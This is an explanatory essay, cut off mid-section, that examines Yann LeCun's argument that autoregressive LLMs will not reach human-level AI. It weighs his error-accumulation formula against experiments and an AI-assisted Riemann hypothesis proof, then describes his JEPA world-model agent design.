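# Yann LeCun's argument that large language models will not reach human-level AI

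## What LeCun claims and what the claim covers

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who received the Turing Award in 2018 for his work on neural networks, argues that large language models will not lead to human-level AI. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Human-level AI means, roughly, AI that matches people across the range of what they can do. LeCun thinks LLMs are useful, and he expects machines to overtake people eventually, but through a different approach. He wants researchers to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video and other sensor data, and that choose their actions by predicting the results.

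### How an LLM learns and writes

An LLM works in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, the first stage, the network reads a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program checks which token did come next and nudges the network's internal numbers so that this token would have scored higher. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the quantity to minimise is

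−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

where p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability the network gives to the second token after reading the first. A confident wrong guess costs a lot, and a confident right one costs almost nothing. Nobody has to label the data, since the text contains its own answers, and researchers therefore call this self-supervised learning. A typical pretraining set holds about 30 trillion tokens, by the estimate in LeCun's *World Models* (2026), the slides of a lecture he gave at Brown University in April 2026.

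The network takes the request as input and produces probabilities for the next token. A program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Researchers call such a model autoregressive because each token depends on the ones before it. LeCun told the 2026 European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) that the network does no reasoning while it produces a single token, according to an edited Chinese translation of the talk, 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. He said models make up for this by producing far more tokens than the answer needs. This is the "chain of thought", in which the model writes out intermediate steps that then become part of its input.

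Developers add to the model after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task and a checker scores them, for example by whether the code passed its tests or the final answer was right. Training then makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable, so the goal becomes success at the task rather than imitation of human text. Tools let the model write a command, such as a web search or a short program, which other software runs. The result comes back as new input, so the model can detect a failure and try again. For images, an encoder turns patches of a picture into lists of numbers that the network reads alongside the tokens. With these additions, the model still produces text one token at a time. It matters a great deal whether LeCun's argument is about this process or only about the text used in pretraining.

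### LeCun's position from 2022 to 2026

LeCun set out his alternative in a June 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its abstract opens with the question of how machines could learn "as efficiently as humans and animals" and proposes an architecture for doing so, but does not assess LLMs. He has been much blunter in recent talks. At Brown, he used a slide to advise anyone interested in human-level AI, in capitals, "DON'T WORK ON LLMs". He also told the audience that the industry has staked hundreds of billions on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he described a huge gap between systems that understand the real world and "systems that understand language, which turns out to be easy" (Nam, *AI pioneer sees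 Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026).

LeCun grants that LLMs can do quite a lot. In Seoul he said that predicting the next word works very well for coding and mathematics. At a Paris conference in July 2026 he said that LLMs can pass the bar exam and write code but are "completely useless, essentially" on real signals such as video or industrial sensor readings (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*).

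LeCun does not promise quick results from his own approach either. He said at Brown that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced that they are on a good path towards human intelligence, without having reached it. His reason was that for 70 years AI has kept proving harder than its researchers expected. The dispute is therefore partly about timing, since LeCun denies that anybody is close.

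LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he says that Mark Zuckerberg backed his research, but that Meta spent 2025 trying to catch up with its rivals on LLMs, believing that scale alone would deliver human-level AI. He also thought the early uses of his approach were industrial, in factories and engines, which suited Meta poorly. He left to found AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which had raised $1.03 billion by April 2026. He therefore stands to gain if investors lose faith in LLMs, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have staked far more money on the opposite view. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports his warning in June 2026 that AI labs faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised prices.

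### The argument, premise by premise

Two definitions carry most of the weight. A world model, in LeCun's sense, is a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that would follow. If s is the state and a the action, the model is a function f with

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ).

Planning means using such a function to choose what to do. The system proposes a sequence of actions, uses f to predict the result of each one in turn, measures how far the predicted final state is from the goal, and changes the sequence until that distance is small. A household robot that could plan would predict that pulling off the tablecloth would send the plates to the floor, so it would lift the plates first.

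Other groups use "world model" more loosely. Some mean video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, and others mean explorable 3D scenes or physics simulators. LeCun excludes all of these. He describes a world model on his slides as predicting in an abstract space, a summary of the scene that omits most of the detail. He would therefore not count a better video generator as progress on his programme.

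His case against LLMs, pieced together from his talks over the years, runs like this:

1. Errors accumulate. An LLM builds on its own earlier tokens, so an early mistake becomes input for everything after it, and the chance of a fully correct answer falls as the answer gets longer.
2. LLMs do not plan. They go from a situation straight to an action, with no step in which they work out what the action would do.
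3. Text carries too little about the world. By LeCun's estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as an LLM gets from its whole training text.
4. Predicting every detail of video fails. Point a camera at the corner of a room, and the next frames depend on who is about to walk in, which no pixel in the current frame reveals.
5. So human-level AI needs another design, one that predicts summaries of what will happen and plans with them. LeCun's candidate is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

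LeCun's claim that text carries too little information does not support his conclusion by itself, because the same kind of model could also be trained on video. He therefore also relies on the claim that video contains too much unpredictable detail for this to work. In his slides, he limits this second claim to continuous, noisy data such as images and sensor readings, and says that generative prediction, in which a model predicts the data itself, "works great for text and other discrete symbol sequences".

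The premise about planning is an empirical claim about current systems. LeCun hedged it at Brown, saying that "almost none" of today's agentic systems, those that act as well as talk, can predict the outcome of their actions. This leaves open whether some already can, and whether a model could learn to do so inside its chain of thought.

LeCun left the premise about accumulating errors out of the Brown slides. One slide describes his own planner as applying its world model "auto-regressively in representation space", with each predicted state feeding the next prediction. If building on its own output were enough to make a system hopeless, his planner would be hopeless too. To count against LLMs in particular, the premise has to rest on something more specific about tokens, or about the lack of any search over alternatives.

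### What "LLMs will not get there" can mean

LeCun's slogan has at least three readings. His statements support each of them at some point, and he moves between them with little notice.

The narrowest reading of LeCun's claim is that a model that learns only by predicting the next token of text will never reach human level. Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* reports that he said almost exactly this at a Paris summit in February 2025, using the phrase "by just training on text". He repeated it in his ECCV keynote, adding that high scores in mathematics and programming make no difference. An interview clip containing the same claim circulated at the end of November 2026, as 新浪网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported, but the wording is so close to the Paris remark that the recording may be much older. This text-only reading is the easiest to defend, but it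 is also the least relevant to the systems people argue about, because the leading models of 2026 have had reinforcement learning and take images as well as text.

A much stronger reading covers every autoregressive LLM, including those with reinforcement learning, tools and images. The slide on which LeCun told researchers not to work on LLMs fits this reading. So does his "complete BS" remark, since the industry he was describing builds these extended systems. In the same list of recommendations at Brown, he told researchers to abandon generative models, and to use reinforcement learning only for corrections when a plan does not turn out as predicted. He was already wary of learning from rewards in his 2022 paper. Wollowski (2024), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, quotes its description of machines that act on "intrinsic objectives" and do not depend on outside rewards,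 human supervision or fixed programs. Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, reported him saying in Seoul that LLMs capture the knowledge in text, images and video but lack a reliable grasp of cause and effect in the physical world. This suggests that his objection is not limited to models trained only on text.

LeCun also claims that today's methods, made larger, will fall short without a new idea. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes part of a May 2025 interview in which he said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI. He also argues against relying on scale in his account of leaving Meta, and in Seoul he argued, in Jo's paraphrase, that the next breakthrough will not come from ever-larger language models. Many people who work on LLMs could accept this version of his argument, but it is very hard to test. Training models by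 reinforcement learning to reason at length was arguably a new idea when it arrived, so a defender of the claim can attribute any later success to it, while a critic can just as fairly say that the result is still an LLM.

LeCun's claim would justify telling researchers to leave the field only if it covered all autoregressive LLMs. When he wants to make the point quickly, he most often gives evidence about text-only models, which does not establish the broader claim.

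### Human-level at what?

The two sides also disagree about what would count as human-level AI. In July 2026 Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, where LeCun also teaches, pointed LeCun to problems that can be solved on paper. LeCun answered by pointing to robots, cars and house cats. But he has conceded a great deal on Wilson's kind of problem. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported that LeCun said in Seoul that today's AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development.

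Every existing system fails LeCun's test. No robot can clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher the first time it is asked, as a ten-year-old can, and no car has reached level 5, which means driving itself anywhere a person could. He is right that this gap is real, and it is strange given that machines can prove theorems. But AMI Labs has not built such a robot either. The lack of one is some evidence that LLMs are missing something, and much weaker evidence that LeCun's design would supply it.

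His examples also mix two standards, what a machine can do and how little practice it needs. He often says that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while developers have billions of hours of recorded driving to train on. A car that drove perfectly after all that training would match the teenager's driving, but it would have needed far more practice. LeCun cares more about the second standard. He defines intelligence on his slides as the ability to solve new problems "with no prior training or with minimal training", and he told the ECCV audience that a system which needed training for a task in advance is only following a recipe.

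This is also why he dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence". He thinks people are specialists, good at a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, calls artificial general intelligence a flawed concept. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has argued with him about this in public. LeCun said people are bad at chess, for example. Hassabis replied that it was amazing "that humans could have invented chess in the first place", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*.

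LeCun's emphasis on new problems can count against his argument. When a model proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, it solves a problem whose solution was not in its training data, even if it was trained on many other proofs. This seems much closer to his own definition of intelligence than to following a recipe, and the model can do it without a physical body.

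## The argument that errors accumulate and that LLMs cannot plan

The first premise in LeCun's argument is that errors accumulate as an LLM's answer gets longer. He gave this premise as a formula in a May 2023 post called *Why autoregressive language models are exponentially diverging and doomed*. An LLM that proves new theorems is hard to reconcile with the premise, because a single wrong step ruins even a long proof.

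### The formula and its assumptions

Take the set of all correct answers to a question. Each token that the model writes has some probability e of taking the answer outside this set, and a probability 1 − e of keeping it inside. If e is the same for every token and the errors are independent of one another, these probabilities multiply, and an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

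If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37% of the time. At 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. LeCun was still showing the formula at New York University in September 2025. His slide included the words "assuming independence of errors" and "not fixable (without a major redesign)", according to PPC Land, a marketing trade site. He left the formula out of his Brown lecture seven months later.

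The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are doubtful. A constant e means that an error is as likely when finishing a common phrase as when choosing the strategy for a proof. Independence means that one mistake doesn't change the chance of another. The formula also assumes that an answer that has left the correct set never returns to it.

This last assumption makes e hard to interpret. If a model gets a sum wrong and corrects it two lines later, the finished answer may still be acceptable, in which case the wrong sum never took it outside the set of correct answers. So e has to be the rate of mistakes that the model never corrects, which could be far lower than the rate of all its mistakes.

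### Mistakes that the model repairs

In 2023 the writer Gwern replied, roughly, that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong intermediate result, check it and replace it. The chance of a wrong final answer goes up with the mistake and comes down again with the correction, so it does not always rise with length. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites Gwern's reply and describes such self-correction as routine in modern models.

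Gwern's reply seems right, but it doesn't answer a subtler version of LeCun's worry. A model is pretrained to continue text that people wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. If its next-token probabilities differ from the human ones by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of d per token, the model is about exp(nd) times more likely than human writers to produce a typical n-token passage of its own. When d is 0.01, that factor is about 22,000 after 1,000 tokens. The longer the model writes, the further it gets from its training data, and the fewer examples it has of how to continue. A car trained to steer by copying a human driver has the same problem. A small error puts it somewhere the human never went, and it has no example of how to get back.

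But text can be unlike the training data without being wrong. If two good mathematicians write up the same theorem, their proofs also diverge exponentially on this measure, and both can be valid. Correctness depends on whether each step is sound given the steps before it.

The subtler argument predicts that models will do worst in fields where people leave their false starts out of what they write, because the text then has few examples of recovering from mistakes. Published proofs in research mathematics leave out the failed attempts, yet LLMs have had some of their greatest successes there. Reinforcement learning probably explains this, because a model that trains on its own attempts, including the mistakes, gets the examples that human text lacks.

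Arbuzov and colleagues also attack the assumption of a constant e. They divide tokens into a few "key" ones, such as factual claims and logical operators, and a majority that grammar and context largely settle. If k of the n tokens are key,

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the rest. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. If 90 tokens in 1,000 are key, with a 1% error rate, and the others are safe, the answer is correct about 40% of the time.

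This is a big improvement on 1 in 23,000, but the chance of success still decays exponentially with n if the share of key tokens stays at 9%. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid exponential decay by hypothesizing that k grows more slowly than n. If k grows like the logarithm of n, the chance of success falls only as a power of n, and if k stops growing, the chance no longer depends on n. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so their curves are "arguments from supporting evidence rather than fitted curves".

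One of their supporting arguments is weaker than they suggest, because majority voting can raise accuracy even when errors are uniform. They think uniform errors could not allow the gain of 17.9 percentage points that came from taking a majority vote over many attempts on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But if each attempt is right 37% of the time and the wrong answers are scattered, the right answer still gets the most votes. With voting, a system can be much more reliable than a single run of its model, even if LeCun's formula describes the single run correctly.

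Checking has a similar effect. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps and a check corrects 95% of those errors, leaving an error rate of 0.05%. The chance of a flawless result is then about 95% at 100 steps, 61% at 1,000, and under 1% at 10,000. The chance still decays exponentially, but it takes about twenty times as many steps to fall to the same level as it would without the check.

### Experiments on long tasks

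In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested the assumption that errors are independent. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. The researchers supplied both the knowledge and the plan, so any failure was in execution.

Accuracy at each step fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers varied the number of mistakes in the record of earlier turns. Models did worse after a record with more mistakes, even when the length was the same, and this was true of larger models too. LeCun's formula understates the problem for these models, because one error makes the next more likely. But training models to reason before answering removed the effect, even though the models were still autoregressive. The best of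 them, GPT-5, carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tried to keep errors from accumulating by using a very large number of LLM calls. They tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to a fresh call of a small, cheap LLM, which received the current position and the strategy but no long history that could mislead it. For each move, they sampled answers until one led by a set number of votes, discarding any that were badly formatted or suspiciously long. The system made every move correctly.

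The system avoids errors mainly by voting. If a model is wrong 1% of the time and the system waits until one move leads by three votes, a wrong move wins only about once in a million decisions, even if all the wrong votes agree. So a long chain of LLM calls won't necessarily go wrong. The experiment provides little evidence about whether LLMs can plan, though, because people had already divided the task into tiny steps and supplied the method for solving it.

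Most real work does not come in such neat pieces. The philosopher Toby Ord looked at less tidy tasks in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), using data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. He found that a simple model fitted quite well, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. Success then halves with every additional stretch of length T:

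P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

where t is the length of the task and T is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is LeCun's exponential again, with working time in place of tokens. Ord also noticed that people's success seemed to fall off more slowly than the model predicts, perhaps because people are better at recovering from a subtask that went wrong.

Time horizons have nonetheless grown very fast. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

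The decay and the growth are compatible because the decay compares short and long tasks for one model, while the growth compares one model with the next. On Ord's formula, an agent with a one-hour horizon completes half of one-hour tasks and about one in 134 million 27-hour tasks. An agent with a 27-hour horizon completes 97.5% of one-hour tasks and half of 27-hour tasks, so a modest-looking gain on short tasks corresponds to a far larger gain on long ones.

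Reliability is still a problem. By the same formula, an agent with a 27-hour horizon reaches 80% success only on tasks of up to about 9 hours, and 99% only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. LeCun is right that small risks of error compound over long unsupervised work. But to conclude that LLMs are "doomed", he would need to show that training, checking and voting cannot reduce the error rate below some level. The formula does not imply such a limit, and experiments so far have not found one.

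### Can a model plan by writing?

The premise that LLMs cannot plan does not depend on the formula. One reason given for it is that an LLM puts every token through the same layers, so it does about the same amount of work on the last word of a cliché as on a one-word answer to a very hard question. The other is LeCun's claim that LLMs act without predicting the consequences. According to Nam, he said in Seoul that any system that acts "in the real world or the digital world" must make such predictions. Software agents are therefore a fair test of the claim, as well as robots.

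Chain of thought is a fairly good answer to the point about computation. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering has run its network 10,000 times, and each run can use the results of the earlier ones. Reinforcement learning favours the chains that end in success, which pushes the model towards spending more tokens on harder problems.

A chain of thought can also contain predictions. A coding agent can write that deleting a certain function will break two other files, and then decide to edit the function instead. This is planning in the ordinary sense, although the model's design doesn't guarantee that it will make such predictions or that they will be accurate. Agents often skip the prediction, run the code and see what happens. That works well in software, where a programmer can undo most mistakes, but it is a bad way to find out whether an irreversible action is safe. This was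 LeCun's other reason in Seoul for wanting systems that predict.

A program can also add an explicit search. In the Tree of Thoughts method, a model proposes several next steps, rates them, drops the bad ones and backs up when it gets stuck. Arbuzov and colleagues cite its result on the Game of 24, in which a player uses ordinary arithmetic to make 24 from four given numbers. GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles without the search and 74% with it.

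LeCun thinks searching this way is hopelessly inefficient. In a conversation with Nvidia's Bill Dally at the company's GTC conference in March 2025, he compared it to writing programs at random, testing them all and keeping one that works. This is possible for short programs, he said, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. He would rather search in a space of abstract representations, where a system can improve one plan gradually.

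His comparison fits blind search much better than it fits an LLM. A program choosing among 50,000 tokens at each position has about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of only ten tokens, and no computer could try them all. A trained model gives nearly all its probability to a few continuations, so the search starts among the plausible ones. The search can still take a great deal of computation. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more efficient method would be valuable, but the amount of computation does not show that the existing one cannot plan.

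### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The hardest test so far came in November 2026 and concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives a simple version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*: the real number of primes up to n stays within roughly √n of the number expected if each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln(x). Hardly anyone expected a proof soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted one might come in 2050, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

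On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check step by step.

Alpöge began in a simpler setting and steered the work towards another in which two ideas could perhaps be combined, and he credits Claude with a crucial late suggestion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The collaboration took months. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, quotes his announcement that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Konstantin Kakaes, who writes the column, thinks the result needed Alpöge's expertise, unlike other recent AI proofs.

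The proof checkers made it certain that the proof was correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported that a separately written checker checked all 1,484,729 declarations behind the main theorems and found no errors.

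If a single bad line invalidated the proof and could not be repaired, the model would have to write about 25 million lines per mistake to have even a 50% chance of success. No LLM is anywhere near that accurate unaided. But Lean rejects any step that does not follow, so an author can find the mistake and try again, and errors do not accumulate. Aaronson noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction so far, while several without one had.

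The proof did not need 17 million lines. Five days later Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, which also passed Rubinstein's checks. Even 76,000 lines is far too long for a process in which uncorrected errors multiply to produce correctly.

### Are mathematics and code special cases?

LeCun had responded to this kind of evidence in Seoul in October, before the Riemann proof appeared. Jo reported that he granted that AI can prove theorems. According to Nam, he said this was because mathematics and code are predictable sequences, while most information in the real world is far less predictable.

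"Predictable" is an odd word for a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years. Many of the lines may be routine once somebody has the idea, but the idea itself was not predictable. LeCun's claim is more plausible if he means that mathematics uses discrete symbols and exact rules, so a model can consider definite alternatives and a program can check which ones fail. That would explain the success without making it trivial. It would also give up much of his original argument, which applied to any long answer from an autoregressive model, including proofs.

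Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), but argued that it will not carry over to much else. He stressed Alpöge's guidance and pointed out that Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over several years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 but led to little outside chess.

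The point about guidance is fair for this proof but weaker for AI mathematics as a whole. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 377 results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt. The comparison with Deep Blue seems wrong insofar as it is about the model, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general model that also writes software and answers questions about medicine.

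Marcus's best point is that the success with the proof depended on reliable tests. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could be catastrophic, also ties the success to such tests but draws the opposite lesson. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". The two disagree about how much of the world has such tests, and about how far skills learned with them carry over to work without them.

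The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how well AI agents do real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation. An agent passes a project if evaluators judge its work at least as good as the human professional's. A proof checker can't make that judgment, and the agent has to keep a long job on track. At first, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models. Agents still fail most of these projects, but a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs improve only where a program can check the answer.

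## The design LeCun proposes instead

LeCun described his proposed agent in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a 2022 position paper that reports no experiments. The agent has a separate world model that predicts the results of its actions, and it plans by running that model. Nothing in an LLM agent's design ensures that it will make such predictions.

LeCun wrote that others had already formulated almost all of the ideas in the paper, and he claimed priority for none of them. Control engineers have used models to predict the results of actions since the 1950s. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, had proposed neural world models for planning by 1990, and the paper cites his 2018 work with David Ha. LeCun's main contribution was to combine such ideas into one agent and propose a way to train its world model. He thought training world models was arguably the main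 obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades.

### Six modules and one cycle

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of tea across a room. Its perception module uses camera images to estimate the current state, such as where the cup and furniture are. The world model predicts the results of possible actions and fills in what the cameras miss, such as a chair leg hidden behind the sofa.

The cost module gives each state a single number, which LeCun calls energy and compares to discomfort. Lower is better. The number has two parts:

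C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s).

IC, the intrinsic cost, is a weighted sum of terms for things like a low battery, too much force on the arm, or spilled tea. The terms are hard-wired, so training never changes them. TC, the critic, is a network that learns to estimate how much intrinsic cost will follow from a given state. Without a critic, the robot would have to simulate far ahead to find out that it shouldn't leave the cup on the edge of a table.

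A short-term memory stores states with their costs, and the critic learns from these records. The actor proposes sequences of actions. The configurator prepares the other modules for the task, for example by priming perception to look for the cup and giving more weight to the cost of a spill. It also has to break big tasks into subgoals. LeCun called the configurator the most mysterious part of the design and left open how it would learn to do this.

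One cycle of planning and acting goes like this:

1. Perception estimates the current state, s₀.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost module adds up the costs of those states.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, going back through steps 3 and 4 until it finds a cheap plan.
6. The robot carries out only the first action, or the first few.
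7. The memory stores the result, and the cycle starts again with a new observation.

LeCun wants the modules to be differentiable, which means a computer can calculate how a tiny change in any action would change the total cost. The actor can then improve the whole plan gradually, without trying alternatives one by one. This works best when actions vary smoothly. LeCun acknowledged that the actor may need a search for discrete choices, which have no halfway option, such as whether to pass the sofa on the left or the right.

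Planning is also slow, and the agent can plan only one task at a time because it has only one world model. For familiar tasks, LeCun therefore adds a policy network that goes straight from a state to an action, much as a practised driver changes gear without thinking about it. The network learns by imitating plans that the full cycle produced earlier. LeCun criticises LLMs for going straight from situation to action, but his agent can fall back on the planner when a situation is new. Chain of thought gives LLMs a partial equivalent of the planner.

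### A plan with a safety rule

A toy problem shows how a safety rule works in this design. An object at position 0 must reach position 3 in two moves, each of 0, 1 or 2 steps. Landing on position 2 is dangerous and costs 10. The cost of missing the target is the squared distance from 3 at the end. The world model is simply sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ. There are nine possible plans, including these four:

| Plan | Predicted positions | Cost of missing | Safety cost | Total |
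|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 2, 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | 2, 4 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The planner selects (1, 2). It needs no rule against starting with a 2, because the world model predicts where that move leads and the cost module penalises the result. The same penalty would work unchanged from a different starting point, which is an advantage over a list of forbidden actions.

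But a penalty is weaker than a prohibition. Suppose the second move can be at most 1, so the only way to reach 3 is through 2. With a penalty of 10, the lowest-cost plans stop safely at 1, at a cost of 4. If the engineers had set the penalty at 3, the lowest-cost plan would go through the dangerous position.

The rule also fails if the world model is wrong. Suppose the floor is slippery, so a first push of 1 moves the object by 2. The model still predicts zero cost for (1, 2), but the object lands on 2. The planner can then replan from the new position and get the object to 3, but the harm has already occurred.

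### Predicting representations instead of pixels

A real robot has to get the state from video. Predicting the next frames pixel by pixel means predicting the detail that LeCun complains is unpredictable, such as leaves, ripples and carpet textures. Uncertainty can also blur the prediction. If a car at a fork is equally likely to go left or right, the single picture with the lowest expected squared error shows a half-transparent car on each road. Early video predictors did produce blurry pictures. Later models avoid the blur by generating one possible future at a time, but they still have to produce all the irrelevant detail, which is LeCun's stronger complaint.

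His alternative is JEPA. Call the video so far x and the next stretch of video y. One encoder turns x into a representation s_x, a list of numbers, and another turns y into s_y. A predictor then tries to get from s_x to s_y, and the training measures how far off it is:

E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

where D is a distance. The extra input z stands for whatever x doesn't reveal, such as whether the car will turn left or right. Trying each value of z gives a set of possible futures. The encoders can leave out the trees beside the road altogether, since no part of the training asks for the pixels back.

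If the model is to help with planning, it also needs to know the action. In its simplest form, the loss for one step is then

L = ‖Pred(Enc(xₜ), aₜ) − Enc(xₜ₊₁)‖² + λR

where xₜ is the observation at time t, aₜ is the action, R is a regulariser, and λ sets how much R counts.

Things that are hard to predict can still matter a great deal. A child about to run into the road is much less predictable than the road, but a driving system needs to represent the child. LeCun's training criteria reward representations that are informative as well as predictable, but the balance between the two depends on the design of the networks. In his 2022 paper, LeCun suggests also training the model to predict some task-relevant quantities, which helps if engineers know in advance what will be relevant. What the encoder keeps also matters for safety, because a cost module that works on representations cannot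 penalise anything the encoder has discarded.

### Collapse and how to prevent it

The regulariser R is there because minimising the prediction error alone has a useless solution. If the encoder turns every image into a list of zeros, the predictor can output zeros and make no errors. Researchers call this collapse. A model that predicts pixels avoids this problem because it can't change the pixels it has to match.

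One remedy is to make the target change slowly. The encoder for y is a running average of the encoder for x rather than being trained directly, and it shifts by perhaps less than 1% at each training step. This often works well, but the all-zeros solution still has zero error, so the loss doesn't rule it out.

A second remedy, which LeCun favoured in 2022, is VICReg. It adds a variance term that penalises any component of the representation whose spread over a batch of examples falls below a threshold. An encoder that outputs only zeros has no spread, so it receives a large penalty. Since the components could still all carry the same information, a covariance term pushes the correlations between them towards zero.

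LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, goes further by specifying the shape of the whole distribution. Over many inputs, the representations should form an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction and no correlation between components. To test this with little computation, the method projects the representations onto many random directions and penalises departures from a bell curve in each. This prevents collapse without needing a slowly moving target.

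### Long plans and hierarchical JEPA

A world model that predicts a fraction of a second at a time is poorly suited to planning a journey to work. If z can take k values at each step, there are kᵗ possible futures after t steps, or about a million when k = 2 and t = 20. Errors can also accumulate from one prediction to the next.

LeCun proposes stacking JEPAs so that the higher ones predict further ahead in less detail. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a cook making crêpes. The top level can easily predict that the cook will mix the ingredients and then fry the batter, but the exact path of the cook's hands is predictable only for a moment. The top level therefore makes a short plan in which each "action" is a condition for the level below to satisfy, such as having the ingredients properly mixed, and the lower level works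 out the movements. A short plan at the top leaves fewer chances for errors to build up, provided that the lower levels can meet the conditions.

Hierarchical planning is the part of the proposal that would matter most for human-level AI, and the least finished. In 2022 LeCun called it largely unsolved, and the first open question on his list was whether anybody could build a hierarchical JEPA and train it from video. Since then researchers have built single-level JEPAs that learn from images and video, and some that plan short robot tasks, such as V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel. But nobody seems to have built the complete agent, with a configurator that learns to find its own subgoals. An LLM trained on many recipes can already break "make crêpes" into sensible steps, but it can't control the hand movements needed to carry them out.

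### When LeJEPA recovers the true variables

A representation with low prediction error may still describe the world poorly. For example, it might mix up an object's position with its colour, which would make planning harder. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that this mixing cannot happen under certain conditions.

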